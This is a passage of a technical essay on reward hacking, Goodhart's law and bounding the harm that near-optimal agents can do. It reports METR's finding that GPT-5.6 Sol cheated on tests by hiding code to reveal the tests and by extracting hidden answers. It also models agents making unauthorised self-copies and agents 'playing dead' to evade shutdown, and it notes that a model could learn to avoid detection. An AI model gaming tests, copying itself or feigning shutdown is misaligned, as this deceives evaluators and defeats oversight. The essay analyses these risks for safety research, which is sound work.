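The theorem guarantees a reversal but not a large one. If the robot's proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0.999999 for the kitchen, the proxy is hackable. But its value for each policy is off by at most 0.000001, so by the 2δ bound an exact maximiser of the proxy loses at most 0.000002. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. They also point out that some reversals are harmless. For example, a policy might score badly at washing dishes but solve climate change, and a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find it.

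An agent can also have the right reward function but make wrong predictions. For example, it may know that an unauthorised copy does great harm but wrongly expect the server to delete the copy at once. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the result to this case. If the agent's model of the world and the true model rank policies differently, and neither gives all policies equal value, they rank some pair of near-optimal policies in opposite orders.

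The paper then proposes a graded definition that ignores small reversals. A pair of policies counts as a reversal only if the two models prefer different policies, each by more than ε. Suppose ε is 0.1, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the predicted outcomes of every action are off by at most 0.001 in total probability. Then no pair can count as long as γ is at most about 0.905.

This definition excludes too much for our purposes. Two policies with a regret of at most ε under the agent's model can't differ by more than ε under that model, so no pair from the agent's ε-optimal set can count, even if one of the two would be catastrophic in reality. Skalse and colleagues suggested a version better suited to judging safety, in which a reversal counts if the *true* values differ by more than ε. In the cleaning example, with an ε of 0.01, the two policies differ by exactly 0.01 under the proxy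 and by 0.99 for the owner, so only the version based on true values alone counts this reversal.

A third definition considers only the policy that is optimal under the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) takes this definition from *Correlated Proxies* (2024). A proxy that correlates with the true reward for some reference policy is hackable if its optimal policy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. In our first copying example, the optimal policy under the utility function is to finish the task without making a copy. If that policy's true reward is at least as high as the reference policy's, the utility function is not hackable in this sense, even though the copying policy's utility is only 0.05 lower.

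### Goodhart's law near the optimum

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once people make it a target. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards, it predicts that pursuing a proxy for the true reward will at first raise the true reward and later lower it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues looked for this pattern in simulated environments such as grids and trees in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They drew true rewards at random, built proxies that differed increasingly from them, and calculated policies that pursued each proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

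They explain the fall by describing a policy as Skalse and colleagues do, by how often it takes each action in each state. These frequencies have limits, since an agent can't take an action more than 100% of the time. At first the agent can change its behaviour in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which also raises the true reward if the two are not too different. When it reaches a limit, it has to raise the proxy in some other way, which may lower the true reward.

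Karwowski and colleagues measure how different two reward functions are by the angle between them, where an angle of zero means that they rank all policies alike. Suppose the true reward may be anything within an angle θ (theta) of the proxy, and the proxy prefers policy B to policy A. They prove that some such true reward prefers A exactly when

(proxy value of B − proxy value of A) / (distance between A and B) < sin θ × (size of the proxy reward)

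The distance is measured between the two policies' frequencies. If the proxy reward has a size of 1 and θ is 10 degrees, the right-hand side is about 0.17. A true reward within 10 degrees of the proxy can then reverse the ranking of two policies whose proxy values differ by 0.05 if the policies are more than about 0.29 apart. If they are only 0.1 apart, no such reward can reverse it. So a small difference in proxy value is dangerous when the policies behave very differently, as they do when only one of them makes a copy.

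The theorem also shows why the last steps towards the optimum are the riskiest. When an agent follows the steepest path, each further change in its behaviour gains less proxy value than the one before. The left-hand side of the inequality therefore falls as the agent approaches the optimum, and a further step would lower more of the possible true rewards. The theorem shows only that *some* true reward within the angle would fall, and the actual one may not.

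An agent could stop as soon as a reversal becomes possible. In the experiments, this prevented every fall but lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. A policy that is safe under every plausible true reward may therefore be far outside a tolerance of, say, 1 per cent.

Some readers doubted that the angle captures the real problem. The researchers introduced their paper in a forum post, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, where a commenter argued that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. The 2δ bound applies if a proxy is nearly right everywhere, but in the standard examples the proxy is badly wrong in some situations. The British in India are said to have offered a reward for dead snakes, so people began to farm snakes. Soviet factories that had to produce a certain number of nails made huge quantities of tiny,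 useless ones.

Someone replying in the same discussion concedes much of this. The angle gives every state-action pair the same weight, whereas people usually judge a proxy by the situations they have already seen. Before anyone farmed snakes, a count of dead snakes was a good measure of success. Someone who has checked a utility function only on ordinary behaviour therefore can't rely on the 2δ bound.

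The harm from the error also depends on how common extreme errors are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) examines how a proxy relates to the true goal as an optimiser selects ever higher proxy scores. If extreme values are more common in the goal than in the error, selecting higher scores continues to help. As extreme errors become more common, selection becomes useless and then harmful.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) works out a harmful case in which the goal averages 1, the error is never less than 1, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. Among options with an error of 1, the goal averages 2, but among options with an error of 100, it averages 0.02. The highest scores come almost entirely from large errors, so an agent within a small ε of the top score would serve the goal about as badly as an exact maximiser. To do better, it would have to accept a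 far lower score.

### A success score that depends on how cheating counts

When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had to distinguish a high score from acceptable behaviour. METR wanted to measure the model's *50 per cent time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. It used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

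The model often cheated, which for METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of set-up. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts:

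| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard the attempts | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count it as success | Over 270 | Not reported |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left it with no data on several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range where it considers its tasks reliable.

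If cheating counts as success, a model gets the same credit for stealing an answer as for solving the task. The harm then fits within the tolerance because it doesn't lower the score. METR's usual rule instead scores cheating the same as an honest failure. Suppose one model solves half its tasks and honestly fails the rest, while another solves the same half and cheats on the rest. Both get the same score under this rule, and only a separate count of cheating can distinguish them.

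The case doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was nearly optimal in any sense, since a time horizon measures what a model can do, not its regret. METR also thinks the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post before publication, but METR reports that this didn't change METR's conclusions.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. Undetected cheating counts as success under all three scoring rules.

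## Checking every near-optimal policy for safety

Watching an agent can miss behaviour that the agent hides. A judge who knows the decision problem can instead find the most harm that any ε-optimal policy could do. If that much harm is acceptable, so is every ε-optimal policy, and the judge doesn't need to know which one the agent follows.

Write H(π) for the expected harm of a policy π, such as the probability that it makes an unauthorised copy, and V* for the value of the best policy. The judge looks for

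the largest H(π) among all policies with V(π) ≥ V* − ε

### A single choice

Suppose the agent makes one choice, and every harmful option is worth at least Δ less than the best option. If the agent takes harmful options with a total probability of p, its regret is at least p × Δ. Since its regret is at most ε,

p ≤ ε/Δ

If a safe option is worth 10, a harmful one is worth 8 and ε is 0.1, the probability of harm is at most 0.1/2, or 5 per cent. An agent can reach this limit by taking the harmful option one time in twenty, which gives it an expected value of 9.9. If the harmful option is instead worth 9.95, ε/Δ is 0.1/0.05, or 2. A probability can't exceed 1, so this bound no longer limits harm, and an agent that always takes the harmful option still counts as near-optimal.

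If an agent doesn't choose at random and always faces the same choice, it either always takes the harmful option or never does, so with options worth 10 and 8 it would have to be safe. But if the tolerance is an average over many situations, the agent can do harm in some of them and behave perfectly in the rest.

The worst policy then does harm in the situations where harm loses the least utility. Suppose the harmful option loses 2 units of utility in 90 per cent of situations, 1 in 9 per cent and 0.05 in the remaining 1 per cent. With an ε of 0.1, an agent can do harm in all the situations where it loses 0.05 or 1, which uses up 0.0905 of the tolerance. The remaining 0.0095 allows harm in another 0.475 per cent of situations, so the probability of harm can reach about 10.5 per cent. A judge who used only the smallest Δ, 0.05, would have found no limit on that probability.

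### Why the search is a linear programme

When an agent acts many times, the harm it does in one state depends on how often it reaches that state. Suppose an agent can open an administrator account while working on its task. Opening the account loses 0.2 utility, but once inside, the agent can copy itself without losing any more. If it opens the account with probability p and then copies itself with probability q, the probability of a copy is p × q. This product makes the search harder because the effect of changing q depends on p.

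The product disappears if we describe the agent by how often it takes each action, as Skalse and colleagues do. Let x be the share of runs in which it opens the account and y the share in which it copies itself. It can't copy itself more often than it opens the account, so y ≤ x. Its regret is 0.2x, so an ε of 0.1 requires x ≤ 0.5. Under the worst policy within the tolerance, y is therefore 0.5, meaning the agent copies itself in half of all runs.

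We have now maximised one weighted sum while keeping other weighted sums within limits, which is a *linear programme*. Standard software solves such problems quickly. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) credits the general method to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. The unknowns are d(s, a), the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. These shares form an *occupancy measure*. They can't be negative, and in every state the time spent must match the arrivals:

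total of d(s, a) over all actions a = (1 − γ) × probability of starting in s + γ × arrivals from other steps

Arrivals are the sum of d(s′, a′) × P(s | s′, a′) over all states s′ and actions a′, where P is the probability of moving to s. With r for the utility of each step and h for its harm, the judge maximises the sum of h × d while keeping the sum of r × d at or above V* − ε. (The shares add up to 1, so V* and ε have to be on the per-step scale.)

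Researchers usually use such programmes for the opposite purpose. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025), for example, maximises one kind of return while keeping others above a minimum. The safety check maximises harm while keeping the agent's own utility above a minimum.

The judge can also use the solution to work out what the worst policy does. As *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains, the probability of an action in a state is that action's share of the time spent in the state. In states the agent never enters, the policy can do anything. The answer therefore holds only for the starting point used in the programme, and an agent that starts elsewhere may do more harm.

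Solving for the best policy and checking only that policy would not be enough. *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (2025) gives an example with two optimal policies. Value estimates can be accurate enough to find the first policy but so wrong in a state off its path that a solver relying on them never finds the second.

The main obstacle is the size of the problem. A problem with 1,000 states and ten actions has 10,000 unknowns, which is manageable, but one in which the agent's choices depend on 40 yes-or-no facts has over a trillion states. The judge must also know every transition probability and have included the relevant harm in h.

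### Finding one policy among many

A judge who can't solve the programme may still be able to ask the agent what it would do in different states. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, show when this works. In their hard case, the agent enters one of 1,024 branches at random. Every step gives the same reward whatever the agent does, so all policies are optimal. Each of 1,024 candidate policies acts unusually on a different branch. Asking about a branch where the agent acts normally rules out only one candidate, so an auditor needs 921 questions to have a 90 per cent chance of identifying the policy.

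An audit can be easy even when there are many optimal policies. An 8 × 8 grid has 3,432 shortest routes from one corner to the opposite one, but an auditor can identify the agent's route with 14 questions by asking for its next move at each square on the route. The branches are hard to audit because almost every question has the same answer for almost every candidate.

An auditor who can only watch the agent act has a much harder task. Suppose there are 1,024 states to consider, and the agent takes some action half the time in normal states and 52 per cent of the time in one hidden state. By Shihab and colleagues' formula, the auditor needs at least on the order of 2.56 million observations. Shihab and colleagues designed the branches to isolate the difficulty and don't claim that every problem is like this.

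Even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour on one problem may not be enough to predict its behaviour on another. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) reports that optimal policies for the same objective typically visit different states or take different actions, but that some behave identically and have different internal representations. Ensembles of these identically behaving policies could do better than single policies when conditions changed, which suggests that the members react differently to unfamiliar situations.

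### Will every near-optimal agent shut down?

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, ask whether a guarantee for all near-optimal policies still holds after a small change in the problem. This matters because developers test an agent in one setting and use it in another. The paper counts an agent as safe if it shuts down. It classes some states as safe, such as being switched off, and assumes that an agent can't leave them.

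A decision problem is *(N, ε)-safe* if every ε-optimal policy takes at most N steps on average to reach a safe state, wherever it starts. To be ε-optimal, a policy must be within ε of the optimal value in every state. This is another worst case over the ε-optimal policies, measuring time until shutdown instead of harm.

For example, suppose an agent has finished its work and loses 0.05 for each further step it stays on, with γ = 0.99. If it stays on with probability q at each step, its regret is 0.05q/(1 − 0.99q). This is below 0.1 only if q is below about 0.67, so the agent shuts down within about three steps on average, and the problem is (4, 0.1)-safe. If the agent loses only 0.0005 per step, staying on forever has a regret of only 0.05, so the problem is not (N, 0.1)-safe for any N.

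A tolerance on average loss would not be enough here. When a step loses 0.05, staying on for ever loses 5, so an agent could stay on for ever in 2 per cent of runs and still lose only 0.1 on average.

Gunter and colleagues' theorem concerns a second problem that closely resembles the first. Two states are close if each action earns nearly the same in both and leads to states that are themselves close. Two problems are close if every state in either has a close match in the other. If the first problem is (N, ε)-safe, there is some distance δ such that any problem within δ of it is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe, provided that its safe states are *isolated*. A safe state is isolated if no other state is within √δ of it.

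In the example, a sufficiently similar problem would be (5, 0.05)-safe. Roughly, the tolerance shrinks because the values differ slightly between the two problems, so a policy must be closer to optimal in the new problem to guarantee that it is ε-optimal in the old one. For small enough changes, the theorem also holds with a tolerance as close to ε and a time limit as close to N as we like.

### Playing dead

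The theorem fails without the isolation condition. Gunter and colleagues add a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown, and make every action that used to lead to shutdown lead there instead. In this state, one action earns a tiny reward and has a tiny chance of returning the agent to activity. If both are 0.001, the agent stays inactive for about 1,000 steps on average before resuming activity. They compare this to digital organisms that "played dead" in evolution experiments.

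The new state is very close to real shutdown because the rewards differ by only 0.001 and the agent nearly always stays there. The two problems are therefore also close, but in the new one no near-optimal policy ever shuts down. A tester who watched for 100 steps after an apparent shutdown would see nothing wrong about 90 per cent of the time.

The problem would be unsafe even if the agent could choose between real shutdown and playing dead. Real shutdown earns nothing, so playing dead is slightly better, and at least one near-optimal policy would never shut down. The counterexample therefore doesn't depend on redirecting the actions, which may seem unfair because it makes real shutdown impossible for any policy.

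Even where the theorem applies, Gunter and colleagues warn that it may not be much use in practice:

- The permitted change may be far smaller than the difference between any real test and real use.
- An agent can resist shutdown for a while, or do damage first, as long as it shuts down soon enough on average.
- Adding a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown to every step makes any problem (1,000,000, ε)-safe, though few people would call this a solution.
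- A language model gives almost every output some small probability, so a requirement that shutdown be certain may be too strict.
- Distances between large problems take a long time to compute. In the worst case, doubling the number of states in both problems multiplies the work by more than 32.

They also doubt that any agent will be near-optimal for a real-world goal, though one may be in restricted settings such as chess. For a fixed policy, such as a given language model, they separately prove a limit on how fast the probability of shutdown can fall as the inputs change. But a more capable model can better tell a test from real use, so its internal representations of the two will be further apart and the limit will guarantee less.

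### Pricing the harm

The obvious way to lower the ε/Δ bound is to make Δ larger. For the agent that loses only 0.05 by copying itself, a penalty of 10 for copying raises Δ to 10.05. With an ε of 0.1, the agent can then copy itself in at most 1 per cent of runs. Lowering that limit to one in a million requires a Δ of 100,000.

A penalty that large can make an agent useless. If honest work carries a one-in-1,000 risk of an accidental copy, a penalty of 100,000 lowers the expected value of working by 100, so the agent gains nothing by starting. Gunter and colleagues describe an extreme case from earlier work, in which every reward is negative except at shutdown, where it is zero. The agent shuts itself down as soon as it can, which is fairly safe but not very useful.

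*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives another way to create a gap. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. Here the follower may choose any response that loses it less than ε, and the leader prepares for the one that is worst for her. Suppose that for each response, the leader has some strategy that makes it better for the follower than any other response by at least Δ, where Δ is larger than ε. The leader can then play the strategy that most favours the response she wants with probability ε/Δ, and her usual best strategy the rest of the time.

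That response now beats all others by at least ε, so the follower has to choose it. If utilities run from 0 to 1, the leader loses at most ε/Δ, which has the same form as the limit on harm. With an ε of 0.02 and a Δ of 0.4, she loses at most 0.05. However, Gan and colleagues prove that finding even a close approximation to the leader's best strategy is NP-hard, so probably no fast method works in every case. Designing the best rules for near-maximisers is therefore much harder than checking one small problem with a linear programme.

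### Adding a constraint

A designer can instead require the agent to maximise utility while keeping the probability of harm below a limit. No gain in utility can justify exceeding the limit, but the agent may go all the way up to it. If the safe option is worth 10, the harmful one 12 and the limit is 5 per cent, the best permitted policy takes the harmful option 5 per cent of the time. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) notes that the best policy under a constraint may have to choose at random.

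Lowering the limit to zero stops the agent from doing harm on purpose, but if all useful work carries some risk, the agent can meet the constraint only by doing nothing.

### Choosing among the near-optimal policies

The tolerance leaves room for choice, so the designer can add a rule such as "take the least harmful ε-optimal policy". In a small problem, the same linear programme finds this policy if harm is minimised instead of maximised. The rule works even when copying is worth slightly more than finishing alone, as long as the safe policy's regret is at most ε. A larger ε helps because there are more policies to choose from. But a judge who knows only that an agent is ε-optimal, and not whether it follows the rule, still has to plan for the most harmful ε-optimal policy.

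A rule can also work without defining harm. Shihab and colleagues suggest penalising an agent for departing from a trusted policy that is already optimal. They subtract λ (lambda) times the distance between the two policies' occupancy measures from the agent's value. Any policy within α of the best score is then within α/λ of the trusted one. In a 6 × 6 grid with 252 shortest routes and an α of 0.01, a λ of 0.02 leaves 16 near-optimal routes, 0.05 leaves two, and 0.1 leaves only the trusted route.

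This moves the problem to finding a policy to trust. It also gives weak protection against rare harm. With an α of 0.01 and a λ of 0.1, the distance can be up to 0.1, so a policy that randomises between actions could still take harmful ones up to 10 per cent of the time.

Another approach makes the training procedure more predictable. *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an algorithm that returns an ε-optimal policy and, except in unlikely cases, takes it from a limited list. With ten states, ten steps and four actions, the list has at most about 8 million policies, while there are about 10⁶⁰ ways to assign an action to every state and step. The judge has far fewer policies to check, but some on the list may still be unsafe.

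### Demanding a smaller loss

Reducing ε lowers the limit on harm in proportion. If the safe option is worth 10 and the harmful one 8, cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the limit from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If the two options are worth the same, reducing ε does not lower the limit.

A problem with infinitely many options may have no gap even without a tie. For example, the harmful options might lose 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on without end. An exact maximiser would never do harm, but for any ε above zero, some harmful option is within the tolerance. Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, find a similar jump for a leader with several followers, each of whom may fall short of its best response by up to ε. As ε shrinks to zero, the leader's worst case generally does not approach its worst case with followers who respond perfectly.

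The next table applies the remedies to the copying agent. Finishing alone is worth 100, and ε is 0.1 unless stated otherwise.

| Remedy | Most copying if a copy makes the run worth 99.95 | Most copying if it makes the run worth 100.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Penalty of 10 for copying | 1% | 1% |
| Constraint of at most 1% copying | 1% | 1% |
| Least harmful ε-optimal policy | 0% | 0% |
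| ε reduced to 0.01 | 20% | 100% |

In the last case, an agent has to copy itself in at least 80 per cent of runs to pass. But the penalty, the constraint and the choice of the least harmful policy work only if the designer thought of copying as a harm. Otherwise they leave the limit at 100 per cent in both columns, while the smaller ε still lowers it to 20 per cent in the first.

### Approximately aligned or safe

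In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) define near-optimality and safety separately. Their agent makes decisions for a society, such as setting tax rates, and its utility function is social welfare, which combines the utilities of all the members. A policy is *approximately aligned* if it is ε-optimal in every state. A policy is *safe* if every action it might take leads to states from which the best policy could still expect a welfare of at least ω. The paper also defines versions of both properties that may fail with a small probability.

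Suppose the best possible welfare is 100 and ω is 60. A policy that ruins the society one time in twenty and otherwise acts perfectly loses 5 on average. It is approximately aligned with an ε of 5, but it is not safe, because it sometimes takes a ruinous action. Conversely, a policy that achieves almost nothing can be safe if it never destroys the chance to do better later.

However, the safety standard is also an average, so it stops an agent from choosing ruin but allows a small risk of it. If an action has a 1 per cent chance of ruin and otherwise leaves a welfare of 100 achievable, the expected achievable welfare is 99, so the action passes.

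Berdoz and Wattenhofer show how to make any policy safe, even one whose workings nobody understands. A separate program estimates the value of each action and blocks those below

γω + the highest possible welfare in one step + a margin for error

An action's value is the welfare of the next step plus γ times what is achievable afterwards. If an action's value exceeds this threshold, at least ω must remain achievable after the next step, even if that step's welfare is as high as possible.

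The margin depends on how accurately the program predicts the effects of actions. If welfare in each step is between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9 and ω is 5 (half the maximum total of 10), the threshold is 5.5 plus the margin, so no action can pass if the margin is 4.5 or more. By the paper's formula, the margin exceeds 4.5 once the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities can reach about 0.001. For example, a program is too inaccurate if it predicts a 10 per cent chance of something that happens 11.4 per cent of the time.

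Approximate alignment requires even better predictions. To guarantee a policy within 1 of the best, their proof needs a divergence about 8,000 times smaller.

When no action passes, the agent stops. Berdoz and Wattenhofer point out that the society is then, with high probability, not in a destructive state. But no one sets its taxes anymore, and their guarantee doesn't cover what happens to it while the agent does nothing.
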